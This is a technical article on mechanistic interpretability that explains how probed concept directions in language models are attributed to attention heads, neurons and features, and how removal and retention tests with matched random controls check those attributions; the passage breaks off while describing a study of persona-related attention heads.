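# Necessity and sufficiency tests for the components credited with writing a concept direction

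## Concept directions and how they are credited to components

Necessity and sufficiency tests check which parts of a neural network produce something that researchers have found inside it. They belong to mechanistic interpretability, which tries to explain what a model does from its internal computations. A typical case starts with a language model that represents a concept, such as positive sentiment, and an attribution method that credits the concept to a few of the model's parts. A necessity test removes those parts and measures how much of the concept disappears, while a sufficiency test keeps only those parts and measures how much of it survives. *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field by Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), defines a set of parts S as necessary for a behaviour B if B disappears when S is removed, and sufficient if B occurs with only S active.

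Both tests need a list of components ranked by credit. The ranking comes from simple algebra, which is correct but easy to read too much into.

### The residual stream

Nearly all current language models are transformers. A transformer cuts text into tokens (words or fragments of words) and holds a vector, a long list of numbers, for each token. In GPT-2 Small, an old and much-studied model, the vector has 768 entries and passes through twelve layers. It starts as an embedding, which depends only on the token and its position, and each layer then adds to it. The vector at any depth, which researchers call the residual stream, is therefore the sum of the original embedding and the outputs of all the previous layers (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021, *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*).

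Attention heads are one of the two kinds of component that add to a token's stream. A head moves information between tokens. It computes a weight for each token up to the current one, takes a weighted sum of values extracted from those tokens, transforms the sum and adds the result to the current token's stream. The attention weights alone don't determine what a head adds. *Logit-Contribution Scoring Identifies Non-Literal Retrieval Heads* (Gema, Alex and Minervini, 2026) illustrates this with a question whose answer is "Yuki" and a context that mentions the Eiffel Tower. One head puts 30% of its attention on the landmark but adds almost nothing in the direction of the answer, while another puts only 8% there and adds a clear contribution towards "Yuki".

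An MLP (multilayer perceptron) block works within a single token's stream. It consists of thousands of neurons, each of which computes one number from the stream and adds a fixed vector, scaled by that number, to the stream. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) gives an example in which heads bring "Golden Gate" and "Bridge" to the same token, where an MLP block can then combine them into a feature for the bridge itself.

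A part "reads" the stream when it takes the stream as input and "writes" to it when it adds its output. Any part that writes is a component, whether it is an attention head, an MLP block or a single neuron. Elhage and colleagues showed that a layer's attention output is the sum of its heads' separate outputs, although textbooks usually present the heads as one joined unit, so each head can be credited separately. An MLP block's output is likewise the sum of its neurons' outputs, apart from a constant bias, so a tally should list either the block or its neurons, not both.

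### Finding a direction for a concept

If a model represents a concept linearly, the concept can be read along a direction in activation space. A common way to find such a direction is to train a linear probe, a simple classifier that learns weights w so that the dot product w·h with the activation h is high when the concept is present and low when it is absent. (The dot product multiplies the two vectors entry by entry and adds up the results.) An even simpler way is the difference of means, which subtracts the average activation over prompts that lack the concept from the average over prompts that have it.

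Tigges, Hollinsworth and colleagues (2023), in *Linear Representations of Sentiment in Large Language Models*, tried both methods on sentiment. They filled a movie-review template with positive or negative words and recorded the residual stream at the adjective. In GPT-2 Small's first layer, the logistic-regression probe and the difference of means gave almost the same direction, with a cosine similarity of 99.1%. A clustering method that did not use the labels gave a direction with a similarity of 83.1% to the difference of means. These two directions are close, but they differ enough that choosing one over the other could change how components are ranked for credit.

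The vector u is the chosen concept direction, scaled to length one. The concept score is u·h at a stated layer and token. The contrast is the mean concept score on prompts with the concept minus the mean on matched prompts without it. In *How Do Linear Probes Emerge?*, Palit, Draye and colleagues (2026) distinguish the score, which is a number for one prompt, from the probe's accuracy, which is a percentage over a dataset. They also give a reason to trace the concept score instead of the model's output. A model that reads an abusive quotation inside a neutral harassment report may predict the harmless next word "removed". An explanation of that output would miss the toxicity, which is present only in the stream.

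A successful probe shows that a concept can be decoded from a layer's activations, but not that the layer computes it. Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026) use refusal as their example of this in *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise*. For sentiment, Tigges and colleagues provide further evidence from Pythia-1.4b, a larger model. They swapped only the part of the activation along the difference-of-means direction between positive and negative prompts. This shifted the model's preference between positive and negative completions by 73.9% on the toy reviews, compared with 0.4% for a random direction. The swap tests how the model uses the direction, not which components write sentiment to it.

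### Splitting the score

The residual stream is a sum, and a dot product distributes over a sum. If e is the embedding and c₁ to cₙ are the outputs that components have written at this token up to this layer, then

h = e + c₁ + c₂ + … + cₙ

u·h = u·e + u·c₁ + u·c₂ + … + u·cₙ

with any constant bias terms collected in a further entry. Each component's attribution score is its own term, u·c. To split the contrast, average each term over the prompts with the concept and subtract its average over the prompts without it. If every prompt has the same token in the same position at the readout, the embedding term is identical across prompts and drops out. In the movie-review case the readout sits on the adjective, so the embedding keeps a share, and a large one if the word itself carries most of the sentiment.

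Direct logit attribution uses the same algebra with the direction that raises the score (the logit) of one output token. Nadaf (2026), in *reward-lens*, applies it to reward models, which grade a text with a single number and so have a built-in fixed direction. For a neuron, the term is the neuron's activation times the dot product of its fixed write vector with the direction. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Do LLMs "Feel"?*, compute this for emotion directions.

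*From Concepts to Components* (Su, Kempe and Ullrich, 2025) ranks heads by the cosine between each head's output and the concept vector. Cosine ignores length, so a head that writes a tiny vector exactly along u outranks one that writes a huge vector at a slight angle. The cosines also don't sum to the score, so this ranking doesn't split the score among the heads.

Splitting the score at the final token also leaves out what components write at other tokens. Tigges and colleagues found that heads 7.1 and 7.5 of GPT-2 Small write sentiment onto the word "movie" near the end of the review, and that later heads read it from there when the model makes its prediction. The split therefore credits the later heads and has no entry for what 7.1 and 7.5 wrote on "movie".

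### What normalisation does to the sum

In the standard design, a normalisation step comes before each attention or MLP layer and before the final output. This step divides a copy of the stream by a measure of its size. LayerNorm, the older version, first subtracts the average entry. The stream itself remains a plain sum of the components' outputs, so the split needs no correction for a direction in the raw stream.

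The components' shares need a correction when the probe reads normalised activations or the target is an output logit. *Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time* (Baroni, Schaeffer and colleagues, 2025) explains that LayerNorm's subtraction and learned scaling factors can be folded into neighbouring weights, but its division cannot, because the divisor depends on every component at once. The usual remedy is to record the divisor during the intact run and treat it as a constant, so that the shares add up exactly again.

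Credits computed with a frozen divisor can still mislead. Suppose a stream has two entries and is normalised by dividing it by its length. If one component writes (3, 0) and another writes (0, 4), the length is 5 and the score along the first entry is 0.6. With the divisor frozen, the first component gets all the credit and the second gets none, yet removing the second component reduces the length to 3 and raises the score to 1. The opposite error occurs when the stream is at (3, 4) and a component adds another (3, 4). The normalised stream does not change, but the frozen calculation credits that component with half the score. *READ* (2026), which covers attribution in video models, raises this second objection and finds that the logit is insensitive to 32–44% of the readout direction.

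Baroni and colleagues measured the error from freezing the divisor in GPT-2 Small. They compared each head's frozen-divisor score with the change in the correct token's logit when they subtracted the head's output from the final residual stream and recomputed the normalisation. Over 1,000 sequences, the discrepancy averaged 49% of the true effect. It was zero in a copy of the model they had fine-tuned to run without LayerNorm.

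Normalisation also links components inside the model. *Correcting Gradient-Based Circuit Localization via Interaction-Aware Backpropagation* (2025) describes the link as zero-sum, because the division shrinks the other components' shares when one component's output grows and amplifies them when that output disappears. This affects removal experiments even when u is a direction in the raw stream, because later components receive rescaled inputs and may write something different.

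### A toy model

A toy model with five components illustrates how credit is assigned. The model has no normalisation and no embedding term, and each number is the amount a component writes along the concept direction. Let x be +1 on positive prompts and −1 on negative ones.

| Component | What it writes | Share of the contrast | Share of the raw score, positive prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | x | 2 | 1 |
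| B | x | 2 | 1 |
| C | 3A (it reads A) | 6 | 3 |
| D | 4, always | 0 | 4 |
| E | −C/2 (it reads C) | −3 | −1.5 |
| Total | 4 + 3.5x | 7 | 7.5 |

The score is 7.5 on a positive prompt and 0.5 on a negative one, so the contrast is 7. D ranks first on the raw score even though it writes the same thing on every prompt, so finding where sentiment comes from requires splitting the contrast among the components instead. E writes against the concept. Elhage and colleagues saw hints of similar components in real models, where some neurons and heads seemed to remove what earlier layers had written.

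Because of E, the positive shares add up to 10 in a contrast of 7, and C alone holds 86% of the total. Signed shares behave this way in real models too, and the effect is much larger. *Through the Looking Glass* (Oskin, 2026) split the logit of the predicted token in a model of GPT-2 Small's design among the model's neurons and attention channels (slices of heads). A median of 53 of these components reached 90% of the net total, but the figure rose to 23,971 when shares were counted by absolute size, which treats opposing writes as part of the answer. A claim that "the top components explain 90%" therefore means little unless the author specifies whether the total is net or absolute.

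### Direct effects, total effects and the two tests

The split is exact, but it only records how much each component contributed. It cannot show what the total would have been without one of them, because another component's contribution may depend on the missing one. C, for example, writes three times whatever A writes, so removing A's contribution would also remove C's.

*The Hydra Effect* (McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues, 2023) gives the standard definitions of direct and total effects. The direct effect of changing a component is the change in the readout when every other component keeps its output from the intact run. The total effect is the change in the readout when later components respond to the alteration. For a score in the raw stream, the direct effect of setting a component's output to zero is its attribution score with the sign reversed. The total effect has no such formula, so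 finding it requires running the altered model. In the toy model, zeroing A directly reduces the contrast by 2, but C and E also lose their input, so the total reduction is 5.

Nadaf describes reporting a component's contribution as a cause, after only reading it off, as a recurring failure of interpretability work. Joshi and colleagues would class this mistake as using observational evidence to support a conclusion that needs an intervention. The mistake matters in practice because Oskin found that removing components lowers the logit much less than the split into contributions predicts.

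Necessity and sufficiency tests are interventions on component outputs. A removal test replaces the outputs of the selected components with something else (zero, an average, or the value from another prompt) and measures how much of the contrast disappears. A retention test replaces the outputs of every other component in the same way and measures how much of the contrast remains. Both results are matters of degree, so "necessary" usually means that removing the components greatly reduces the contrast.

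A component can pass a necessity test and fail a sufficiency test, or the reverse. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, show this with two small circuits. When an output needs both of two inputs, each input is necessary but not sufficient, and when either input is enough, each is sufficient but not necessary. *A Theory of Conditional Collapse under Low-Rank Weight-Space Ablations* (2026) proves a related result for a simplified model, in which the effect of copying a component's value in from another prompt and the effect of ablating the component depend on different quantities, and neither effect bounds the other without further assumptions. Redundancy alone can make the tests disagree, because when several components each carry enough of the signal, inserting any one of them produces the result but removing any one of them does not prevent it.

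## What an explanation of a probed direction has to explain

The claim that some components "explain" a concept direction is ambiguous, because a model and a probe together give researchers at least five things to measure. Joshi and colleagues advise naming the quantity, or estimand, first. For a probed direction, the candidates are:

- the concept score on one prompt
- the contrast between prompts with the concept and prompts without it
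- the accuracy of a fixed probe, which keeps its old direction and threshold after the intervention
- the accuracy of a retrained probe, which researchers fit from scratch to the altered activations
- the model's behaviour, such as the next token it predicts

A removal or retention test can target any of these, and the same components can pass with one target and fail with another.

The toy model from the previous section shows how this happens. Its score is 4 + 3.5x, so a probe's threshold is 4 if it is halfway between the classes. We can add a component F that writes x along a direction at right angles to the concept direction, and assume that later layers read only F's direction. F contributes nothing to the score, but a new probe can still find sentiment along F's direction.

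| Set to zero | Score, positive prompt | Contrast | Fixed probe | Retrained probe | Behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 7.5 | 7 | 100% | 100% | Intact |
| A | 5 | 2 | 100% | 100% | Intact |
| D | 3.5 | 7 | 50% | 100% | Intact |
| A and B | 4 | 0 | 50% | 100% | Intact |
| F | 7.5 | 7 | 100% | 100% | Lost |

Removing A reduces the contrast by 71%, but the fixed probe still makes no mistakes because the two classes remain on either side of its threshold of 4. Real activations scatter around their class averages, so a smaller contrast would usually reduce accuracy somewhat. Removing D doesn't change the contrast, but it pushes both classes below the threshold. This error comes from using zero as the replacement value. A and B together are necessary for the whole contrast but irrelevant to what the model does.

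Accuracy is also a weak target because very different probes can share it. Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026), in *Decodability is Not Causality*, trained logistic-regression probes for truth on Gemma-2-9B-Instruct. They described each probe in terms of features from a sparse autoencoder, a separately trained network that rewrites an activation as a sum of a few fixed directions. Training accuracy stayed between 98% and 100% whatever penalty they put on large weights. But the 30 features with the largest weights differed greatly between the unpenalised probe and the most heavily penalised one, with an overlap of only 0.07 on a scale where 1 means identical. Anyone explaining a truth probe therefore has to specify which probe they mean.

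### What a retrained probe can still find

Jiang (2026), in *Refit the Probe*, measured the gap between fixed and retrained probes in small models that track a running state, such as the nesting depth of brackets or whether the bits read so far contain an odd number of ones (parity). Jiang projected the probe's direction out of the activations and fitted a new probe to what was left. The new probe recovered the original accuracy in every case Jiang checked. In a transformer's first layer on the bracket task, for example, accuracy was 100% both before and after the projection.

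Suppose a model stores a binary fact y twice, as h = (y, y), and the probe reads the first copy. Deleting the first coordinate leaves (0, y). The fixed probe is now useless, but a retrained probe can recover y perfectly from the second copy, and behaviour suffers only if later layers read the first. Jiang saw both outcomes. Deleting the probe's direction reduced the bracket transformer's task accuracy by close to a third, but reduced the accuracy of models trained on parity by at most 4.9%.

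Models that lost little accuracy on parity could still depend on the information. Jiang kept deleting directions, fitting a new probe each time, until the probe did no better than chance or 100 directions were gone. On parity and a similar task, this removed 78–98% of the models' above-chance accuracy in nine of ten combinations of model and task. Deleting random sets of directions of the same size removed at most 4%. One training run of Mamba, a recurrent alternative to the transformer, was an exception. After 23 directions were deleted, a new probe scored 51.4%, barely better than guessing, but the model solved the task as well as before.

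Jiang deleted directions, not components, but the distinction applies to components too. Removing the top writers of a sentiment direction may leave other components writing sentiment elsewhere in the stream. That doesn't matter if the claim is only that the removed components write this direction, but if the claim is that the model gets its sentiment information from them, a retrained probe should fail too. Even if it does fail, the new probe may simply have trained badly. *When Answer Decodability Is Not a Decision* (2026) warns against treating a failed fit as evidence that the information is absent.

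### Separate components for the score and the next token

Palit and colleagues tested whether the concept score and the model's behaviour depend on the same parts. They used difference-of-means directions for toxicity, sentiment, reasoning and truthfulness in Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.2-1B. A concept can be decodable at a layer that does not compute it, so they read each direction at the layer where the average score on positive examples rose most steeply, rather than where the probe was most accurate.

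Palit and colleagues tested units smaller than heads or MLP blocks. They replaced the MLP blocks with a cross-layer transcoder, which is trained to rebuild the blocks' outputs from sparse features. Each feature reads the residual stream at one layer and can write to it at that layer and later ones. They froze the attention patterns and normalisation, traced contributions back from a target through these features, and kept enough features to account for 80% of the effect. They built two graphs this way for each prompt, one traced from the probe score and one from the next token's logit. They then removed the features found only in the probe's graph, those found only in the token's graph, and those found in both.

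The table gives the average score after each removal and, in brackets, the share of prompts on which the model's top next token changed. Each concept had 50 prompts.

| Model, concept, layer | Intact | Probe-only removed | Token-only removed | Shared removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma, toxicity, 22 | 102.52 | 41.28 (0%) | 101.82 (100%) | 36.50 (38%) |
| Gemma, sentiment, 21 | 28.31 | −12.11 (0%) | 28.70 (100%) | 0.57 (30%) |
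| Gemma, reasoning, 15 | −21.44 | −16.39 (0%) | −20.91 (92%) | −11.24 (17%) |
| Gemma, truthfulness, 14 | 41.87 | 29.84 (25%) | 41.84 (100%) | 2.93 (67%) |
| Llama, toxicity, 14 | 0.43 | −0.10 (0%) | 0.43 (100%) | 0.67 (78%) |
| Llama, sentiment, 15 | −0.47 | 2.40 (0%) | −0.48 (100%) | 0.45 (25%) |
| Llama, reasoning, 9 | 0.60 | 0.39 (0%) | 0.57 (100%) | −0.33 (58%) |
| Llama, truthfulness, 1 | 0.11 | 0.11 (0%) | 0.09 (100%) | 0.08 (17%) |

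Toxicity in Gemma is the clearest case. Removing about 190 probe-only features cut the score by 60% and never changed the next token, while removing about 347 token-only features changed the token every time and barely changed the score. Palit and colleagues call this a double dissociation, a term from brain research for two injuries that each damage a different ability and spare the other. Set size doesn't fully explain the result. The token-only sets in Gemma were up to four times as large as the probe-only sets, but in Llama the token-only set for toxicity was smaller (about 203 features against 244), and removing it still changed the token every time.

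The result is weaker for truthfulness. In Gemma, removing the probe-only features lowered the score by only 29% and changed a quarter of the next tokens. In Llama, removing them changed the score by 0.001, compared with 0.020 for removing the token-only features. The Llama probe was right just 55.2% of the time, and its graph had about 11 probe-only features, so there was very little to explain.

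The sentiment test in Llama has a different problem, which is that all its prompts were negative reviews. Removing the probe-only features took the score from −0.47 to 2.40. Palit and colleagues count this as the correct direction because the score rose towards zero, but it ended five times as far from zero on the positive side. Without positive reviews for comparison, we can't tell whether the model lost the distinction or every score shifted upwards. The sentiment features in Gemma give some reason to suspect a uniform shift. The most informative one appeared in 87 of 100 prompts and fired almost equally on positive and negative reviews, so it seems to mark the text as a film review. Like D in the toy model, such a feature can contribute to the score on every prompt without contributing to the difference between positive and negative reviews.

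The last column of the table shows that Palit and colleagues go too far in concluding that representing a concept and generating text rely on circuits that don't overlap causally. In Gemma, the shared features moved the score more than the probe-only features did for every concept except sentiment, and they also changed 17–67% of the next tokens. The experiment does establish that a concept score can be lowered substantially without changing the model's top prediction, although the probabilities behind that prediction can still move when the change rate is 0%. The paper and its appendices don't compare these results with the effect of removing random features. They also contain no retention test, so it remains unknown whether the probe's graph is sufficient for the score.

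### Whether an unused direction needs a mechanism

If removing a set of features lowers the toxicity score but doesn't change the model's behavior, the features may not explain anything worth explaining.

One view is that an explanation of a probed direction only has to account for the probe's score. The model's components produce that score, and people act on it. An operator whose toxicity monitor raises an alarm wants to know what triggered it, even if the next token is harmless. *Detection Without Correction* (2026) describes probes that were useful for detecting hallucinations, although pushing activations along their directions corrected 0% of them across several architectures and model sizes. A system can still use such a detector to decide when to abstain, and an engineer would want to trace the causes of its false alarms. The next token is also a narrow test of use, because a model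 might use its representation of a toxic passage many tokens later, or only when a user asks about the passage.

The opposing view is that a direction the model never uses needs no mechanism. The algebra of the residual stream can divide any direction, even a random one, among the components and rank them by how much they write to it, so a ranking is not evidence that the model has a mechanism for the concept. Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020) made this argument experimentally in *Amnesic Probing*. They removed linguistic properties from the language model BERT and measured the effect on its word predictions. How well a probe could read a property did not correlate with how much the predictions depended on it. *Representation in large language models* (2025) discusses a philosophical version of the argument, Harding's "Use Criterion", under which activations represent something only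 if the system uses the information to perform its task. The paper accepts a similar condition but objects to tying it to one task, since that makes claims about representation less general.

Later experiments mostly support the second view's premise that a probe can read a concept from a direction the model doesn't use. *Probe-Geometry Alignment* (2026) reports a probe in Pythia-70M that detects memorised text. Projecting out the probe's direction cut the signal at that layer from 0.643 to 0.161, but the model still reproduced the text. In *Capacity, Responsiveness and Alignment* (2026), discarding directions that predicted a concept but had little causal effect improved median steering by 29% and reduced detection accuracy by only 3%.

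Tiwari and colleagues found a more complicated pattern inside a direction that the model does use. Projecting their truth direction out of Gemma-2-9B-Instruct changed 18.1% of its true-or-false answers. They then ranked features in two ways, by alignment with the probe and by how sensitive the answer was to them. Removing features that ranked high on both lists changed 13–27% of answers, depending on how many were removed. Removing features that ranked high only on probe alignment changed 6%, and removing random features changed 1%. Yet the probe-only features shifted the probe's reading almost five times as much as the shared features did (0.24 against 0.05), despite changing fewer answers.

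This result does not directly count against attribution scores, because alignment ignores how strongly a feature fires. Tiwari and colleagues also selected 16 features by their contribution to the probe's reading, which depends on both alignment and activation. Removing these features changed 17.6% of answers, nearly as many as removing the whole direction. An attribution score is a contribution of this kind, so it should be a better guide than alignment alone, at least for a direction that the model uses.

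Each view is right about a different claim. The claim that certain components produce a probe's score only requires accounting for the score and, preferably, the contrast. The claim that they are the model's mechanism for judging sentiment also requires evidence that later computation uses the direction. Tigges and colleagues provided that evidence for sentiment in Pythia-1.4b with swaps that moved the model's preferences along with the direction. For most concepts that researchers have probed, the second claim needs its own test.

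### How a readout can reward the wrong components

An effect on behaviour, the obvious evidence of use, can come from components that have nothing to do with the concept. Eftekharizadeh (2026), in *What Would Falsify It?*, found this while studying whether a model reuses the computation that produced its answer when it explains that answer. The experiments traced how an inserted cue naming an answer option influenced the answer and the explanation that followed.

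In Qwen3-1.7B, the top 24 of 476 components in the first ranking recovered 91% of a cue's effect on the answer over 35 questions, 2.85 times as much as random components of the same kinds from the same layers. A similar ranking for the explanation, based on the change in the next-token distribution at one position, gave a ratio of 2.42. On separate questions, that ratio fell to 1.85, below the threshold of 2 that Eftekharizadeh had set in advance for this check. The effect was also only 0.57 times its own spread, against a threshold that was again 2.

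The likely cause is that the readout responds to generic importance. Replacing almost any highly active component disturbs the text, whatever information it carries. Suppose this disturbance ranges from 0 to 2 across components, with an average of 1, and a few components also carry the cue. If the cue's effect through them is 10, they rank highest and easily outscore a random set. If it is 0.1, the components that disturb the text most rank highest, and they score almost twice as high as a random set even if none of them carries information about the cue. Matching the random set on layer and type removes only part of this advantage, and the cue's effect on the explanation was tiny.

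Eftekharizadeh then returned to the answer, where the effect was large, and scored the same components in the same model over the whole sequence instead of one position. The ratio fell from 2.85 to 1.28, and a single random component reproduced 104% of the full effect. The new readout added up disturbances at many positions where the cue made little difference.

Another of Eftekharizadeh's experiments directly separates out the part of the effect that doesn't depend on the cue. Copying activations from the answering run into the explaining run moved the explanation readout by 0.194, where 1 is the effect of changing the cue. Activations from a run with a different cue moved it by 0.189. Nearly all of the effect was common to both cues, and Eftekharizadeh traced it to misaligned token positions. With a neutral comparison of the same length, the difference between the cues was −0.0017 (interval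 −0.041 to 0.022).

In Llama-3.2-3B, decoding the cue well did not show that the model used it. A linear model of the cue explained 95% of the variation it was meant to capture, but erasing the corresponding direction moved the explanation readout by only 0.28% of the natural effect. That movement was statistically clear, but a direction fitted in the same way to scrambled labels reproduced 61–76% of it. Eftekharizadeh concludes only that use is "not established", rather than absent, because the model could use the cue through another direction or a nonlinear code.

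A concept score is a narrower readout than a whole next-token distribution, but a component's general importance still affects it. Removing an early component that many others depend on can change u·h on every prompt. The contrast between the two kinds of prompt cancels any change that is equal on both, but not damage that shrinks all later outputs in proportion. A removal test on the contrast therefore still needs a matched random control.

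## Removing the top-ranked components

With the contrast as the target, a removal test of the top-ranked components has six steps:

1. Split the prompts into a ranking set and a held-out set, each with matched positive and negative prompts.
2. On the ranking set, compute every component's attribution score, sort the components, and fix a replacement value for each one, such as its average output.
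3. Run the intact model on the held-out prompts and record the contrast.
4. Run it again with the outputs of the top k components replaced, and let every later component respond to the altered stream.
5. Subtract the new contrast from the original one to get the loss, and repeat for several values of k.
6. Repeat steps 4 and 5 with many random sets of k components that match the ranked set in type and, where possible, in layer.

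The held-out prompts are needed because a model has so many neurons that some will score high on any one set of prompts by luck. The random sets show how much damage comes from removing k arbitrary components.

In the toy model, the loss can be very different from the attribution score. With equal numbers of positive and negative prompts, the average output is 4 for D and 0 for every other component. Replacing one component at a time with its average gives these results:

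| Component removed | Attribution score | New contrast | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | 2 | 5 |
| C | 6 | 4 | 3 |
| B | 2 | 5 | 2 |
| D | 0 | 7 | 0 |
| E | −3 | 10 | −3 |

C ranks first, but removing it lowers the contrast by only half its score, because E writes against the concept in proportion to C and stops when C is removed. A has the same score as B, but removing A lowers the contrast more than twice as much, because C takes its input from A. Removing E raises the contrast by 3. The effects of single removals aren't additive either, since removing A and C together lowers the contrast by 5, the same as removing A alone. Removing components in rank order lowers the contrast by 3 for C, 5 for C and A, and 7 for C, A and B, while their scores add up to 6, 8 and 10.

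### When the test cannot fail

All of these discrepancies arise because later components read the removed ones. Suppose instead that nothing between the removed components and the readout takes their outputs as input. The new score is then the old score with the removed terms swapped for their replacements:

u·h′ = u·h − Σ u·(c − r)

The sum runs over the removed components, and r is each one's replacement value. If r is the same on every prompt, it cancels when we subtract the mean over negative prompts from the mean over positive ones. This leaves

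loss = sum of the removed components' attribution scores.

The k top-ranked components have the highest total score of any k components, so no random set of the same size can beat them, whatever the model does with the concept. This makes the test circular, except that scores from the ranking prompts may not hold on the held-out prompts. In the toy model, the test would be circular if we read the score after C but before E, because removing C would then lower it by exactly 6.

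This circularity affects any experiment that measures the score right after the attention layer it alters, because heads in the same layer run in parallel and don't receive each other's outputs.

A later readout makes the test more informative if the layers in between process what the removed components wrote, as they often do. Oskin cites earlier work on a four-layer model in which later components removed about 90% of one head's output, and follows its advice to check direct attribution with activation patching, which changes a component's output and reruns the model. Removing components at earlier tokens is similarly informative because they write nothing to the readout token's stream and can affect its score only through later heads. Researchers can also change the target, for example to the text the model generates, or change the prompts, for example by ranking components on film reviews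 and testing them on restaurant complaints. New prompts don't remove the circularity, but they test whether the same components write the concept in a different setting.

*The SuperActivator Mechanism* (2025) ranked heads by their weights instead of their measured outputs, based on how well the weights align with a concept both in where the heads attend and in what they write. It then removed heads in that order and, right after the attention update, measured the gap in concept strength between the top 5% of token positions and those in the middle of the range. Removing the most aligned heads first reduced the gap more than the average of 64 random orderings for 80 of 83 pairs of concept and model. No later component could respond to the removals, but the result was not guaranteed, because a head with well-aligned weights may still write very little on real text.

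A simple safeguard is to report both the loss predicted by the attribution scores and the measured loss. For C in the toy model, the predicted loss is 6 and the measured loss is 3. Even a close match is informative if later layers could have responded, since it suggests that on balance they neither relied on the removed components nor compensated for their removal.

Removing the top-ranked components sometimes has little effect. *Steering Awareness* (2025) studies a model that detects when someone has added a vector to its activations. Removing the five heads that contributed most in any one layer changed the detection rate by less than 3%, which the paper attributes to other components compensating.

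### The emotion circuits

Wang and colleagues ran one of the most direct removal tests on concept directions, but much of the result may be arithmetic. They asked Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct to reply to everyday scenarios in one of six emotions, such as anger or fear, and computed a direction for each emotion at every layer. They ranked the neurons in each layer by their average projection onto that layer's direction. To rank attention heads, they zeroed each one in turn and measured how much the projection fell just after the layer's attention output was added to the residual stream. That drop is the head's own projection, so both rankings use attribution scores, although Wang and colleagues present the head ranking as a causal analysis that heads require.

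Wang and colleagues then zeroed the top k components in every layer at the last token of 480 new prompts, with k up to 128 for neurons and 8 for heads. They reran the model and added up the projections over all layers. For neurons, the total fell sharply at k = 2 and k = 4 and then levelled off, and the curve for heads had a similar shape. Zeroing random components from the same layers, averaged over ten draws, had little effect. To test sufficiency, they also injected emotion signals into the same components. They conclude that a few neurons and a handful of heads dominate emotional expression. But k counts components per layer, and the model has 28 layers, so k = 2 removes 56 neurons and k = 8 removes 224 heads.

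The readout explains at least part of the fall. Each layer's projection uses the same direction that Wang and colleagues used to rank that layer's components, so zeroing the top neurons directly removes the largest terms from the sum. Adding up the layers counts the same missing output several times, because whatever a neuron writes stays in the residual stream. If a neuron in layer 20 writes 1 along a direction that stays the same through the last layer, layer 27, zeroing it lowers the summed score by 8 even if no later component responds. The real directions change between layers, but in the deeper layers their cosine similarity never falls below 0.85.

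The early plateau is also partly a result of removing the largest contributors first. If four neurons contribute 8, 4, 2 and 1, removing them in that order reduces the total by 8, then 12, 14 and 15. Any set of unequal positive contributions, removed from largest to smallest, gives a curve that flattens. A very early plateau does show that the writing is concentrated in a few neurons, but not that the model would lack the emotion without them.

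Another problem is that the score is a raw projection, not a contrast between emotions. A neuron that writes along the anger direction whichever emotion the prompt requests would rank high, and zeroing it would lower the anger score. D in the toy model does this and contributes nothing to the contrast.

Wang and colleagues repeated the experiment on Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, where the results are less clear. The table gives the fall in the summed score, which for the ranked sets is an average over the six emotions.

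| Removed from each layer | Top-ranked | Random |
|---|---|---|
| 2 neurons | 143 | 0.3 |
| 8 neurons | 298 | 0.8 |
| 32 neurons | 472 | 3.1 |
| 128 neurons | 632 | 9.8 |
| 512 neurons | 807 | 41.7 |
| 1 head | 107 | 129 |
| 2 heads | 201 | 171 |
| 3 heads | 255 | 240 |
| 4 heads | 312 | 210 |
| 8 heads | 512 | 323 |
| 10 heads | 463 | 358 |

Each fourfold increase in k, the number of neurons removed per layer, adds 155 to 175 to the loss, with no plateau up to 512. The results for heads are harder to reconcile with the claim that a handful of heads are decisive. Removing one random head per layer caused more loss than removing the top-ranked one, and at three heads per layer the random sets caused 94% of the loss that the ranked sets did. From four heads per layer on, removing the ranked heads causes clearly more loss, but removing random heads still causes more than half as much.

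### What a random control has to match

The random neurons in that table were a weak baseline. A neuron picked at random writes in a direction almost at right angles to any given concept direction, so zeroing it barely changes the projection. *Geometric Evolution Maps* (2026) shows this even more clearly, although it deletes directions instead of components. Projecting out a concept direction removed 66.3% of the separation between classes on average, over 2,500 times the median effect of a random direction. This shows that deleting just any direction doesn't have the same effect, but geometry almost guaranteed that result. In a space with d dimensions, a random direction captures on average only 1/d of what lies along a fixed one, which is about 0.03% in a model with 3,072 dimensions.

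A fairer control makes a change as large as the one being tested. *Gathered, Not Admitted* (2026) rescales the random direction so that it removes exactly as much length from the activation as the concept's direction does. Removing the concept's direction still reduced task performance by between 0.113 and 0.193, compared with between −0.013 and 0.007 for the random one. For components, Eftekharizadeh recommends matching on layer, kind and generic importance. Generic importance is the hardest to match because researchers first have to measure it, for example on prompts unrelated to the concept.

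Random heads can do a lot of damage, so leaving out the control is also risky. Pinier, Opiełka and colleagues (2026), in *Which Attention Heads are like the Human Head?*, zeroed heads in 17 models that had to complete abstract patterns such as AAABAAA, where the next symbol is B. They removed heads in several ranked orders and compared each with five random sets of the same size. In Llama-3.1-70B, accuracy was 71.5% before any removal. After they removed 800 of its 5,120 heads, the results were:

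- 0% when they chose heads by their measured effect on the answer
- below 50% (the median) when they chose heads at random
- 63.5% when they chose "novelty heads", which attend to the symbol that appears only once

The novelty heads matter less to the task than randomly chosen heads, since removing them causes a smaller loss. Without the random sets for comparison, the eight-point loss from removing the novelty heads might be mistaken for evidence of a small but real contribution.

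Pinier and colleagues also found that removing 130 "repetition heads", which attend to repeated symbols, lowered the model's accuracy by 5.5 points. After the removal, a classifier could still identify the abstract pattern from the outputs of later heads with 100% accuracy. The repetition heads therefore contribute to the answer, but the model's representation of the pattern doesn't depend on them.

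### The persona heads

In *Steering at the Source*, Izawa, Minegishi and colleagues (2026) avoided the circularity by ranking heads on internal directions and then judging the text the model wrote. They studied six personas, including evil, sycophantic and humorous ones, mainly in Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. For each head, they subtracted its average output under neutral system prompts from its average output under prompts that requested the persona. They scored the head by the dot product of this difference with the same difference for the whole attention layer. Heads 3, 5 and 28 in layer 20 scored highly for every persona.

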